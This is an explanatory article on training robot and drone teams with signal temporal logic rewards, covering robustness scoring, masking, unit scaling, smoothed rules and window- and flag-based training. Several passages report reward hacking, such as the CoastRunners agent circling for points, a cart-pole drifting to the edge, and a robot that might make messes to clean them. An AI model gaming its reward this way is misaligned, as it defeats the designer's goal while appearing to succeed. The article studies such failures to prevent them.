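# Training multi-agent teams on signal temporal logic rewards, and the problem of reward hacking

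## What are learning-enabled multi-agent systems, and what is reward hacking?

A learning-enabled multi-agent system is a network of agents, such as robots, vehicles or drones, that perceive, predict or act partly through learned components, usually neural networks. For example, a team of four drones might watch a forest for wildfire, each carrying a camera, a radio and a battery. On each drone, one neural network detects smoke and flame in the camera image, another predicts where the fire front and the neighbouring drones will be in half a minute, and a third uses these outputs to produce flight commands. The drones depend on one another, because they cannot cover the forest if they all fly to the same valley.

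Engineers can train the third network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviour, usually in simulation, and shifts towards whatever earns a higher score. A designer may define the score by hand or compute it from a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating timed requirements on measured quantities, such as "reach the site within 60 seconds and always stay 2 metres apart". With either method, training can produce a high score even though the forest is badly watched. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some of them turned to temporal logic in the hope of preventing it.

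*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of slides from March 2025 by a team funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), lists warehouses, autonomous driving and earthquake recovery as further uses. The team says that human operators typically control multi-agent systems, and that researchers understand single learning agents fairly well but do not yet know how to design safe groups of them.

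Most of the evidence on wildfire drones comes from simulators, often crude ones. According to the review in *FIRE-VLM* (2026), earlier work typically assumed simplified sensing, flight and fire behaviour. The drone in that paper trains in a more detailed simulated fire. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response* (2026), drones learned on a grid of 20 by 10 cells over 1,000 practice runs, in five stages of 200. They stayed close to the walls of the grid early on, then gradually explored closer to the fire in the later stages. All the training curves come from a single training run, so another with a different random start might look quite different.

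### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a model known as a Markov decision process. The state is a description of the situation at one moment: for a single drone, its position, speed and battery charge, the burning areas and the wind. The action is what the agent does next, say a turn or a change of speed. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function pays a number after each step. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its action from what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return, where

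return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now adds about 0.36 to the return.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next, so how the agent got there makes no difference. The designer has to put enough into the state to make this true. If the state leaves out the wind, the assumption fails, because yesterday's fire maps then help predict where the fire will go. It also fails when a task has a deadline and the state has no clock, because a drone's chance of reaching a site 500 metres away within a 60-second limit depends on how many seconds have passed.

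The learning algorithm runs the policy many times without access to the transition rule, records the reward from each run, and changes the network's parameters to make higher-reward behaviour more likely. The designer's purpose influences this process only through the reward.

### Several learners at once

With several learners, the model becomes a Markov game. The agents share one state, but each picks its own action and has its own reward function, and the next state depends on all their actions together. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each drone has five possible moves, four drones have 5⁴ = 625 combinations at every step, and ten drones have almost ten million. The Markov assumption also weakens for any one drone, because the other drones are part of its environment and their policies keep changing during training.

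Designers can give all agents the same reward or give each its own, and both choices have drawbacks. Suppose the team earns a point for each burning area that at least one drone has in view. No drone can then increase its own reward by reducing the team's, but a drone that contributed nothing earns as much as the one that found the fire. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions, and which moments, earned a shared reward. Individual rewards make credit assignment easier, but two drones that each earn points for the flames in their own camera may both fly to the largest blaze.

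Each drone also sees only part of the state. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a logic for writing requirements on teams, lists this first among four difficulties. The others are goals that tie the agents together, requirements that even domain experts find hard to formulate, and algorithms that need more computation as the number of agents grows. The paper describes a team by several graphs at once, for example one for who can sense whom and another for who can reach whom by radio. A drone behind a ridge may drop out of the sensing graph but stay in the radio graph. The NSF-funded team adds that uncertainty in the learned components affects the network itself. For example, if a drone's detector misses a neighbour, the drone flies as though the neighbour were not there.

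Some requirements apply to the team rather than to any single robot. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates local safety properties from global ones. Each robot can check its distance from an obstacle using its own state, but the distance between two robots, or whether the radio network is still connected, depends on their joint state.

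Centralised training with decentralised execution is one way to handle this gap. During training, the algorithm uses the joint state and other global information, which a simulator can readily supply. Afterwards, each agent runs its own policy using only local information. For example, the algorithm may use the positions of all four drones to train a drone's policy, but over a real forest that drone has to fly using only what it can observe.

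### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI described the classic observed case, an agent it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish fast and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time, just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

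Circling was the better strategy under the game's scoring, so the learning algorithm had worked correctly, and a stronger one would if anything have found the lagoon sooner. DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and explained that this one had changed the optimal policy. Shaping rewards avoid this if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent receives a reward equal to the change in some fixed measure of progress. A boat that circles back to its starting point then loses whatever it gained on the way.

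OpenAI's explanation for such cases was that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, and so fall back on proxies that are imperfect but easy to measure. Hand-written rewards also tend to be sums, and in a sum a surplus in one term can buy off a shortfall in another. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used a typical one as a comparison. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles, and its reward was

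−c₁ × (distance to the goal) + c₂ × (sum of the distances to the obstacles).

The arm's behavior depends on the two weights. If c₂ is large, the arm may get more reward by backing away from the obstacles than by reaching the goal, and if c₂ is small, it may get more by taking a short cut through an obstacle. The designer uses trial and error to find weights that work, and has no guarantee that the policy with the highest return meets the requirement.

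The same problem could arise in the wildfire team. Suppose the designer wants early warning of new fires and gives each drone 1 point per second for every burning hectare in its view. A drone above a known six-hectare fire earns 6 points a second. If it leaves to search the next valley for 50 seconds, it gives up 300 points, and a new one-hectare fire, if it finds one, earns it only 1 point a second. The drone therefore scores highest by hovering over the known fire, which provides no early warning.

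### The turn to logic

Li and colleagues gave reward hacking as a reason for their work. In their example, taken from earlier literature, an office robot earns a reward whenever it cleans up a mess, so it may learn to make a mess first. They used "reward hacking" to mean the difficulty of accurately expressing a complex specification as a reward function. On that view, the problem arises because the designer translates the specification badly, and the remedy is to automate the translation.

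The designer writes a temporal-logic formula, and a fixed set of rules turns it into a number for each run, called its robustness, which becomes the reward. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size gives the margin. Li and colleagues used a close relative of STL that does not require a time limit on every part of the task. Their formula for the robot arm amounts to "eventually reach the goal and stay there, and always keep clear of both obstacles". The robustness of an "and" is the lower of the two scores, so extra distance from the obstacles cannot make up for missing the goal. The same rule would have kept the boat from earning a positive reward in the lagoon, because a boat that never crosses the line violates "eventually finish", however many targets it hits.

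In simulated trials, Li and colleagues found that their policies learned faster than policies trained on hand-written rewards and ended with higher robustness. A Baxter robot also learned to place a piece of toast using their method. Comparing policies by robustness favours the method, because only their policies were trained on it. A policy that exploited a badly written formula would also score well on robustness.

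In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) used STL itself and defined reward hacking as behaviour in which an agent maximises its total reward by exploiting the reward function, and acts in unwanted or unsafe ways as a result. Their example was the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The traditional reward is 1 for every time step at which the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart is within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Each run stops after a fixed number of steps, so a policy can get the maximum reward while the cart drifts slowly towards the edge. They wrote that training typically produces this drift, and they counted it as reward hacking.

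Their replacement formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees and the cart within 0.5 units at all times, and the cart's speed, from any moment on, to eventually fall below 0.01. The agent with the STL reward balanced the pole for longer from early in training. This is only limited evidence that the formula prevents reward hacking, because the training curves track how long the pole stayed up and how much reward the agent earned, not drift. The formula also tightened the limits on angle and position, so the improvement may not come from the logic alone. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh also knew about the drift beforehand and wrote a clause against it, so the result doesn't show whether an STL reward would help with a loophole that nobody has noticed yet.

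Their second experiment used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to a random point. The hand-written reward had four error terms, with coefficients between 0.0002 and 0.004 that suggest a lot of tuning. The STL formula required only that the drone get within 5 centimetres of the goal in 5 seconds while turning no faster than 5 degrees per second, and the agent trained on it learned faster. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh acknowledge that quantities on different scales contribute unequally to robustness, which can make training erratic. A wildfire formula that mixes metres with degrees Celsius could have this problem.

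Both papers describe training one agent at a time. Belta later applied the idea to groups of robots in an NSF project he led. The project's summary, Boston University's *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, describes a plan to guide learning with a measure of how well the robots satisfy a temporal-logic specification. The plan also included control barrier functions, a tool from control theory that keeps a system inside a safe set, so that safety would not depend on that measure alone.

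The project behind the 2025 slides is part of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that NSF launched with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme supports rigorous work on the safety of autonomous systems that incorporate learning, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. The project has five aims: a logic for requirements on teams, which Zhao and colleagues published; statistical verification; reinforcement learning on rewards from that logic; training that withstands the gap between simulation and reality; and realistic simulators. The question "How to avoid reward hacking in LE-MASs?" appears next to the third aim. LE-MASs is the team's abbreviation for learning-enabled multi-agent systems.

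Alongside this question, the slides propose decentralised learning on rewards from the team logic and using automata to reduce the number of practice runs needed. They contain no argument that either would stop reward hacking. The logic reward could be read as the intended remedy or as the likely next source of the problem. NSF's public list of papers from the award includes the team logic and a method for checking drone swarms in operation, but none of the listed abstracts deals with reward hacking. Deshmukh, who in 2019 had proposed STL rewards as a remedy for reward hacking, also co-authored the team logic. More than eight years after Li and colleagues proposed formulas as a solution to reward hacking, a project that builds its rewards from such formulas still listed it as an open problem.

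## How does signal temporal logic turn a requirement into a number?

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 as a language for checking traces, the recorded sequences of states from single runs. Originally, a formula was either true or false of a trace. That result does not distinguish a robot that stops a centimetre short of its goal from one that never moves, so it gives a learning algorithm little information about how to improve. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) replaced the true-or-false result with a number for a closely related logic, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) did the same for STL. The rules in the 2010 paper are still the usual ones, and *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic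 Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) gives essentially the same definitions.

### The language and its scoring rules

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f computes a number from the state x. "The robots are at least 2 metres apart" becomes (distance between the robots) − 2 ≥ 0. Larger formulas grow out of smaller ones by a short grammar:

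φ ::= true | f(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂

A formula φ is any of the five forms on the right, and its parts may themselves be formulas. The interval [a,b] is a time window that starts a seconds and ends b seconds after the moment of evaluation. The other operators are abbreviations. "φ₁ or φ₂" stands for "not (not φ₁ and not φ₂)", "eventually φ" for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ". Operators can also be nested. For example, always[0,600] eventually[0,60] (the drone is within 50 metres of the site) requires that, from every moment in the first ten minutes, the drone is within that range at some point in the next 60 seconds.

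Each operator has a true-or-false meaning and a matching rule for robustness:

| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) is at least 0 at t | the value of f(x) at t |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both are true at t | the lower of the two values |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one is true at t | the higher of the two values |
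| always[a,b] φ | φ is true throughout the window | the lowest value of φ in the window |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment in the window | the highest value of φ in the window |
| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some moment t′ in the window, and φ₁ is true from t up to t′ | the nested rule below |

"Always" works like a long "and" over all the moments in the window, and "eventually" works like a long "or". "Until" combines them. If ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t, the rule is

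ρ(φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂, t) = max over t′ in [t+a, t+b] of min( ρ(φ₂, t′), min over t″ from t to t′ of ρ(φ₁, t″) ).

Each moment t′ at which φ₂ might come true gets a score, which is the lower of φ₂'s value at t′ and φ₁'s lowest value up to then. The value of "φ₁ until φ₂" is the highest of these scores.

### An example by hand

Suppose robots A and B move for four seconds, and a recorder notes their positions once a second. They must always stay at least 2 m apart, and A must eventually come within 1 m of a goal:

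always[0,4] (distance between robots − 2 ≥ 0) and eventually[0,4] (1 − A's distance to goal ≥ 0)

| Time (s) | Distance between robots (m) | Separation margin | A's distance to goal (m) | Goal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | −8.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Robustness** | | **0.5** (lowest) | | **0.8** (highest) |

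The robustness of the whole formula is min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5.

A designer who only cares about separation during the approach could write "stay 2 m apart until A is within 1 m of the goal". With t′ = 3, the goal margin is 0.8 and the worst separation margin on the way is 0.7, so the result is the smaller value, 0.7. With t′ = 4, the goal margin is 0.4, so the result is at most 0.4. Every earlier t′ gives a negative number. The robustness is the largest of these results, 0.7. The close pass at 4 seconds no longer counts because A has already arrived.

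### What the sign and the size mean

Robustness is sound, meaning its sign agrees with the verdict. Donzé and Maler state that if the robustness is r, the verdict stays the same as long as every margin changes by less than the size of r. In the example, the formula would still hold if each distance from the position sensors were off by less than half a metre.

A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether a requirement is satisfied. If the robots' closest approach is exactly 2 m, "at least 2 m apart" is true and its negation is false, but both have robustness 0 because negation only flips the sign. Fainekos and Pappas therefore claim only that a strictly positive value means the requirement is satisfied and a strictly negative value means it is violated. Other papers adopt a convention for zero. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan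 and Deshmukh, 2020) counts it as satisfied, while *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires a value above zero.

The number can also understate how safe a trace is, by an amount that depends on how the formula is worded, so two designers who mean the same thing can end up with different rewards. One of Fainekos and Pappas's examples is a signal x that stays at 0 and must always lie between −2 and 2. The formula "x > −2 and x < 2" has robustness 2, which is the true margin. The formula "x is between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1" allows exactly the same signals but has robustness 1. They also give a formula that no signal can violate, "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", whose robustness for this signal is 0.

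### Masking

Only one of the ten margins in the table, the separation at 4 seconds, sets the score of 0.5. If robot A parked exactly on the goal, the goal part would rise from 0.8 to 1.0, but the total would stay at 0.5. The total would also stay at 0.5 if the robots kept 10 m apart for the first three seconds. Widening the gap at 4 seconds would raise the score to at most 0.7, because the separation of 2.7 m at 2 seconds would then limit it.

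This is masking, which Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. They point out that it makes it harder for a learning algorithm to find improvements by exploring, because many changes in the right direction don't change the score. Masking happens because the score takes a minimum, which is also why extra distance from an obstacle can't make up for a missed goal.

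Masking can hide dangerous behaviour as well as progress. The separation margin cannot fall below −2, because the distance between two robots cannot be negative. The goal margin starts at −8 and stays below −2 until A comes within 3 m of the goal. Until then, the goal margin alone determines the score. A run in which the robots collide scores the same as one in which they stay 20 m apart, provided A gets equally close to the goal in both. Early in training, A rarely gets within 3 m, so the reward usually contains no information about collisions.

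### Metres, seconds and degrees

The minimum compares numbers without their units, so when predicates measure different quantities, the choice of units can change the score. Suppose the robots must also always have at least 60 seconds of battery life left, and the lowest reading in the run is 75 seconds. The battery margin is 15, and the total is min(0.5, 0.8, 15) = 0.5, as before. If the designer writes the battery requirement in minutes, the margin for the same run is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, which becomes the total. The seconds in a time window don't cause this problem, because they only determine which moments count.

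Changing the units of a margin never changes its sign, so it doesn't affect whether the requirement is met, but it does change what training pushes towards. Kapoor and colleagues asked a controller to keep a cart within 0.1 of the centre of its track and its pole within 12 degrees of upright, and noted that the robustness could never exceed 0.1, the limit on position. With the angle in degrees, the pole on a perfectly centred cart could lean by 11.9 degrees before the angle affected the robustness. With the angle in radians, where 12 degrees is about 0.21, the angle would start to affect it at roughly 6 degrees.

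The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical range, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1. But the designer has to choose those ranges, and the choice determines which part of the formula dominates, much as the choice of weights does in a hand-written reward. Varnai and Dimarogonas list "scale-invariance" as a desirable property of a robustness measure, but it only concerns multiplying every score by the same factor, so it doesn't cover converting seconds to minutes, which changes only one score.

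### Other scoring rules and their price

Several researchers have replaced the minimum with a rule that depends on more than the worst term. They only need to choose a rule for "and", because "always" is an "and" over time, and changing signs gives the rules for "or" and "eventually".

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no rule for combining scores under "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent. Soundness means that the sign of the result matches the verdict. Smoothness means that the rule has no jumps or kinks, which helps algorithms that follow gradients. Idempotence means that combining equal scores returns that same score. If one score is zero and the other is positive, the verdict flips when the zero score changes sign, so a sound and continuous rule must return 0, however large the other score is. Raising either score alone from zero, while the other stays at zero, therefore leaves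 the result at 0. A smooth function with zero slope in both of these directions also has zero slope when both scores start to rise together. But idempotence requires the result to rise from 0 to ε when both scores do, which is a contradiction.

The next table applies five rules to the final "and" in the robot example. The first column of results uses the scores above, 0.5 for separation and 0.8 for the goal. In the second, A parks exactly on the goal. In the third, the robots pass 1.8 m apart, which violates the formula.

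| Rule for "and" | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 1.0 | −0.2 and 0.8 | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Log-sum-exp (β = 1) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.51 | No |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.73 | −0.10 | Yes |
| Softmax (ν = 3) | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Smoothened-Summation-Subtraction (μ = 0.3) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.14 | No |

**Log-sum-exp** replaces the minimum of the scores ρ₁, …, ρₙ with −(1/β) log(e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₙ)), and the maximum with (1/β) log(e^(βρ₁) + … + e^(βρₙ)). The result is smooth, and a larger β brings it closer to the true minimum or maximum. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) showed that the error of a single minimum or maximum over N terms is at most (log N)/β, so it can grow with the length of the time window. The smoothed minimum underestimates the true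 minimum, which is why the table shows −0.05 for a run that satisfies the formula.

The smoothed maximum overestimates the true maximum, which is the more dangerous error in a reward. Suppose a drone that cannot stop in mid-air must eventually come within 1 m of a point, and a run has five time steps. If it circles the point at 1.2 m, its margin is −0.2 at every step and it never satisfies the formula. If it flies almost straight over the point, its distances might be 1.2, 0.2, 1.6, 3.0 and 4.4 m, and it succeeds with robustness 0.8. With β = 1, log-sum-exp gives the circling drone 1.41 and the successful one 1.32. A small β therefore reverses the order of the two runs in this constructed case, although Li, Ma and Belta state that smoothing leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With β = 10, the order is correct.

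**Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness** (AGM) first scales every score to lie between −1 and 1. If all the scores are positive, it adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. If any score is zero or negative, it replaces the positive scores with zeros and takes the ordinary average. Improving any part of a satisfied formula therefore raises the result, and high scores on some parts can't offset a violation of another, so the rule is sound. However, the result jumps at the boundary between the two cases: with a goal score of 0.8, it falls from about 0.34 to 0 as the separation margin shrinks to zero. Varnai and Dimarogonas also warn that rewarding every improvement so generously can trap a learner in a local optimum on complex tasks.

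Their own proposal, which later work calls **softmax**, is a weighted average in which the lowest score has the most weight. It is sound, and it avoids kinks except where scores tie for lowest. They designed it to have the shadow-lifting property. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) describes this as an increase in the result whenever a run makes partial progress, but the formal condition only requires the result to rise with each score at points where all the scores are equal. Elsewhere, the result can fall when a score improves. In the table, when A moves from 0.2 m away to exactly on the goal, the result drops from 0.54 to 0.52, because the better score loses weight faster than it grows.

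**Smoothened-Summation-Subtraction** (SSS) is a rule designed specifically for rewards. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, start from the average of the n scores and subtract a penalty for the gap between the best and the worst:

( ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ) ) / n

δ is a smoothed version of the gap, and erf is a standard S-shaped function that makes the penalty proportionally heavier for large gaps. The rule is smooth and idempotent, so by the proof above it cannot be sound. Singh and Saha prove a weaker "aggregate soundness". The result is positive if all the scores are positive, and negative if they are all negative or if scores of both signs add up to less than zero. When scores of mixed sign add up to more than zero, the result may be positive despite a violation, as in the table, where the robots pass too close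 to each other and the result is still 0.14.

Singh and Saha argue that a reward does not need to be sound, because training on a formula too strict to satisfy can still produce good behaviour. This is reasonable for training, but if the reward is unsound, a reader can't tell from its sign whether a run met the requirement. Singh and Saha went back to ordinary robustness to judge their trained controllers.

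They compared the five rules on six simulated robots. The formulas for the walking robots combined speed, height and sometimes angle. Controllers trained with SSS travelled furthest on all six robots. A one-legged hopper covered 17.3 m, against 12.1 m with the ordinary minimum, and a four-legged robot covered 85 m against 35 m. But the formulas did not require distance. The hopper only had to reach a speed of 0.5 within 15 time steps, repeatedly, without falling over. SSS rewards speed beyond that threshold, whereas the minimum often ignores it. Where the formula had a safety part, both rules satisfied it in at least 99 of 100 test runs. On three of the six robots, the ordinary minimum left a slightly larger average margin.

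The comparison also put log-sum-exp, whose hopper barely moved, at a disadvantage. Singh and Saha tuned the settings of their own rule but took log-sum-exp's β = 1 from earlier work. With that setting, the error can reach about 3 over the 21 time steps of the hopper's safety window, while the height and angle margins are around 1 or less. They tested each trained controller 100 times, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

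**Temporal robustness** measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. Donzé and Maler introduced it because ordinary robustness gives the same value to three signals that reach the same peak within a window, even if one stays positive for most of the window, another spikes briefly, and the third only just makes the deadline. For a predicate, "left" temporal robustness is how long its truth value has already stayed the same, counted as positive if it is true and negative if it is false. The minimum and maximum rules then apply as before. In the robot example, A arrives at 3 seconds and the window closes at 4. A could arrive up to a second later without missing the deadline, so the goal part has a temporal robustness of 1 second.

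A positive temporal robustness means the requirement is met and a negative one means it is violated, but zero, as with ordinary robustness, could mean either. Temporal robustness also jumps whenever a predicate changes its truth value, and it ignores distance, so a robot that stops 99 cm from the goal scores the same as one that arrives at the same moment and stops on it. Wang and colleagues therefore also use a combined measure, the lowest ordinary robustness over all delays up to a chosen limit. The goal part of the example keeps its 0.8 with a limit of one second but falls to −2.0 with a limit of two seconds, because A would still be 3 m from the goal when the window closed.

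## How is one agent trained on a robustness score?

Standard reinforcement learning expects a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but robustness depends on the whole trace. The mismatch matters even for a short task such as "visit A within the first 60 steps, then B within 10 steps of that":

eventually[0,60] (at A and eventually[0,10] (at B))

Suppose a robot stands halfway between A and B. If it has just come from A, it should go on to B, but if it has not been to A yet, it should turn towards A. Its position is the same in both cases, so a policy whose only input is the position cannot choose correctly in both.

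Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) point out in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that deadlines cause the same problem when the state does not include a clock.

Robustness also has the wrong form for a return, which is a sum over steps. The robustness of "eventually" is a maximum over steps, and that of "always" is a minimum. The robustness of the full formula is also undefined until the trace is long enough to evaluate it, so the agent's first few moves give it nothing to learn from.

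Linear temporal logic is an older language without clock times. Designers can translate its formulas into automata, which are finite-state machines that track progress through the task. Aksaray and colleagues considered this translation difficult for STL because of its time bounds, although *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) pursues a finite-state approach.

### A window of past states

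Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing history by making the agent's state a list of its last τ positions. The 2016 paper does the same. The formula must be an outer "always" or "eventually" with a time limit, applied to a shorter inner formula. The list only has to be long enough to decide the inner formula. In the example, B may come up to 10 steps after A, so τ is 11, which covers the current position and the ten before it.

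Both papers use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every combination of state and action. Jones and colleagues changed the algorithm to suit the maximum. After each run, they worked backwards through it and at each step kept the larger of the present score and the estimated future score, instead of adding the two.

Aksaray and colleagues changed the reward but not the algorithm. They dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β from the log-sum-exp approximation to the maximum, which leaves a sum. The agent can therefore receive e^(βρₜ) at each step for an "eventually" formula, or −e^(−βρₜ) for an "always" formula, where ρₜ is the robustness of the inner formula on the window that ends at step t. A second version of the reward, meant to maximize the probability of satisfaction, replaces ρₜ with 1 if the window satisfies the inner formula and 0 otherwise.

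They claim that the second version lowers the satisfaction probability by at most (log n)/β, where n is the number of windows in a run. The proof assumes that dropping the logarithm never changes which policy is best. This holds when comparing single runs but can fail for averages over many runs. Suppose β = 50, as in their experiments, and an agent must eventually enter either of two regions. It can reach the first in 90% of runs but stay for only one step, or reach the second in 50% of runs and stay for four. Each step inside earns e⁵⁰, so the first choice earns about 0.9 × e⁵⁰ on average and the second about 2 × e⁵⁰. Training would favour the second, and the satisfaction probability would fall from 90% to 50%. With eight windows, the claimed bound allows a loss of only about 4 percentage points.

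This is a constructed case. It would not have shown up in Aksaray and colleagues' simplest test, where the agent could enter the target region and stay there, and 99.9% of runs succeeded. A larger β also makes the bound look tighter, but it produces enormous rewards (e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹), and they acknowledge that this slows learning.

The main drawback of the window is the number of possible windows. If the agent can be in m places, there are up to m^τ, and Q-learning needs to visit each one many times.

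### One score at the end of the run

Li and colleagues gave their robot arm a single reward at the end of each run, the robustness of the whole trace, and did not use a window. Their learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, weights each run in a batch by exp(robustness/η), so the best runs count most. It then shifts the policy towards the actions in those runs. A limit on how far the policy may move in one update determines η.

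This works with continuous positions and speeds, and operators can nest to any depth. In the harder of two simulated tasks, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without revisiting any, over 500 steps. The policy's inputs were joint angles, joint speeds and the gripper's position, and they didn't include which goals the arm had already visited. But the policy had separate parameters for every time step, so it could use the step number instead of memory as long as each run went much the same way. If the arm fell behind, it would receive commands meant for a later stage.

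A single robustness score is a weak learning signal. One score for a 500-step run does not show which steps produced it, so the algorithm must infer this by comparing many complete runs. For the toast-placing task, training the Baxter robot took 80 updates with 10 runs each. At about 6 seconds a run, that is 80 minutes of motion. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training and treated the space it would fill as a region with a penalty.

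### A score for each slice of the run

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh objected that a single score at the end gives every state in the run equal credit or blame. Their method removes the outer "always" or "eventually", which must have no time limit, and scores the inner formula separately at each step. The score for step t uses only a short slice of the trace, starting at t. The agent can't learn from the step until the slice ends, but the slice is much shorter than the run. In the cart-pole experiment, the slice was 15 steps long and runs lasted up to 500.

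The policy still takes only the current state as input, so the method helps with the timing of the reward but does not give the policy memory. The robot halfway between A and B would still lack the information to choose which way to turn.

Adding up the scores instead of taking their minimum also changes the meaning of "always". Suppose one run has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, and another has 0.5 at all four steps. The first run violates the formula and the second satisfies it, but the first has the higher total reward before discounting (2.5 versus 2). High scores at some steps can make up for a violation at another, just as one term in a hand-written reward can make up for another term. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh do not report a policy that exploited this.

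The slice can also be too short for the formula's deadline. Their quadrotor formula gave the drone 5 seconds to get near its goal, but a slice of 100 steps at 5 milliseconds each covers only half a second. A drone on course to arrive in three seconds therefore gets a negative score for distance, even though it will be on time. This reward favors getting close as soon as possible, which is stricter than the formula requires.

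### Flags in place of the window

Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler observed that the agent rarely needs its exact path (*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, 2020). For a patrol task, it only needs to know how long ago it visited each site. They replaced the window with one counter, or flag, for each timed part of the inner formula.

For "eventually[0,5] (at A)", the flag is set to 1 when the agent is at A and falls by 0.2 each time step the agent is elsewhere, until it reaches 0. For an "always" part, the flag rises while the condition holds and resets to 0 when the condition fails. The agent's state is its current position plus the flags.

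One of their test formulas shows how much this saves:

always[0,12] (eventually[0,5] (at A) and eventually[0,5] (at B))

The agent moves on a grid of 36 cells, and a window must hold six positions to decide the inner formula. If each position could be any cell, there would be 36⁶ = 2,176,782,336 windows. Only 902,500 of these are possible, because the agent moves at most one cell per step, sideways or diagonally. With flags, there are 36 cells × 6 values for A's flag × 6 values for B's flag = 1,296 states.

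The next table shows the same calculation for shorter limits between visits, along with the time Venkataraman and colleagues needed for 10,000 training runs on a laptop.

| Steps allowed between visits | All windows | Possible windows | States with flags | Training time, window | Training time, flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46,656 | 1,936 | 324 | 21 min | 6 min |
| 4 | 60,466,176 | 115,600 | 900 | 290 min | 18 min |
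| 5 | 2,176,782,336 | 902,500 | 1,296 | out of memory | 24 min |

Between the last two rows, one extra step multiplies the number of possible windows by almost eight but increases the number of flag states by less than 50%. Even with the shortest limit, where both methods fit on the laptop, learning with the window took ten times as many training runs to reach similar results.

Because the flags record whether a condition held but not by how much, Venkataraman and colleagues rewarded satisfaction and left robustness to future work. They state the same bound as the 2016 paper and drop the logarithm in the same way in their proof, so the two-region example applies here too. The logic they cover allows only two layers of timed operators, so it excludes a formula such as "A, then B within 10 steps, then C within 10 more", which has three.

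### Choosing the times first

Another way around these limits is to learn a model that predicts the next state, then search for actions whose predicted traces satisfy the formula. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh did this in 2020 with an evolutionary search. The planner can score a complete predicted trace, so it can handle a wider range of formulas. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) note in *TGPO* that an accurate model can be hard to learn, that its errors build up over long runs, and that the search may require too much computation for a robot with many joints.

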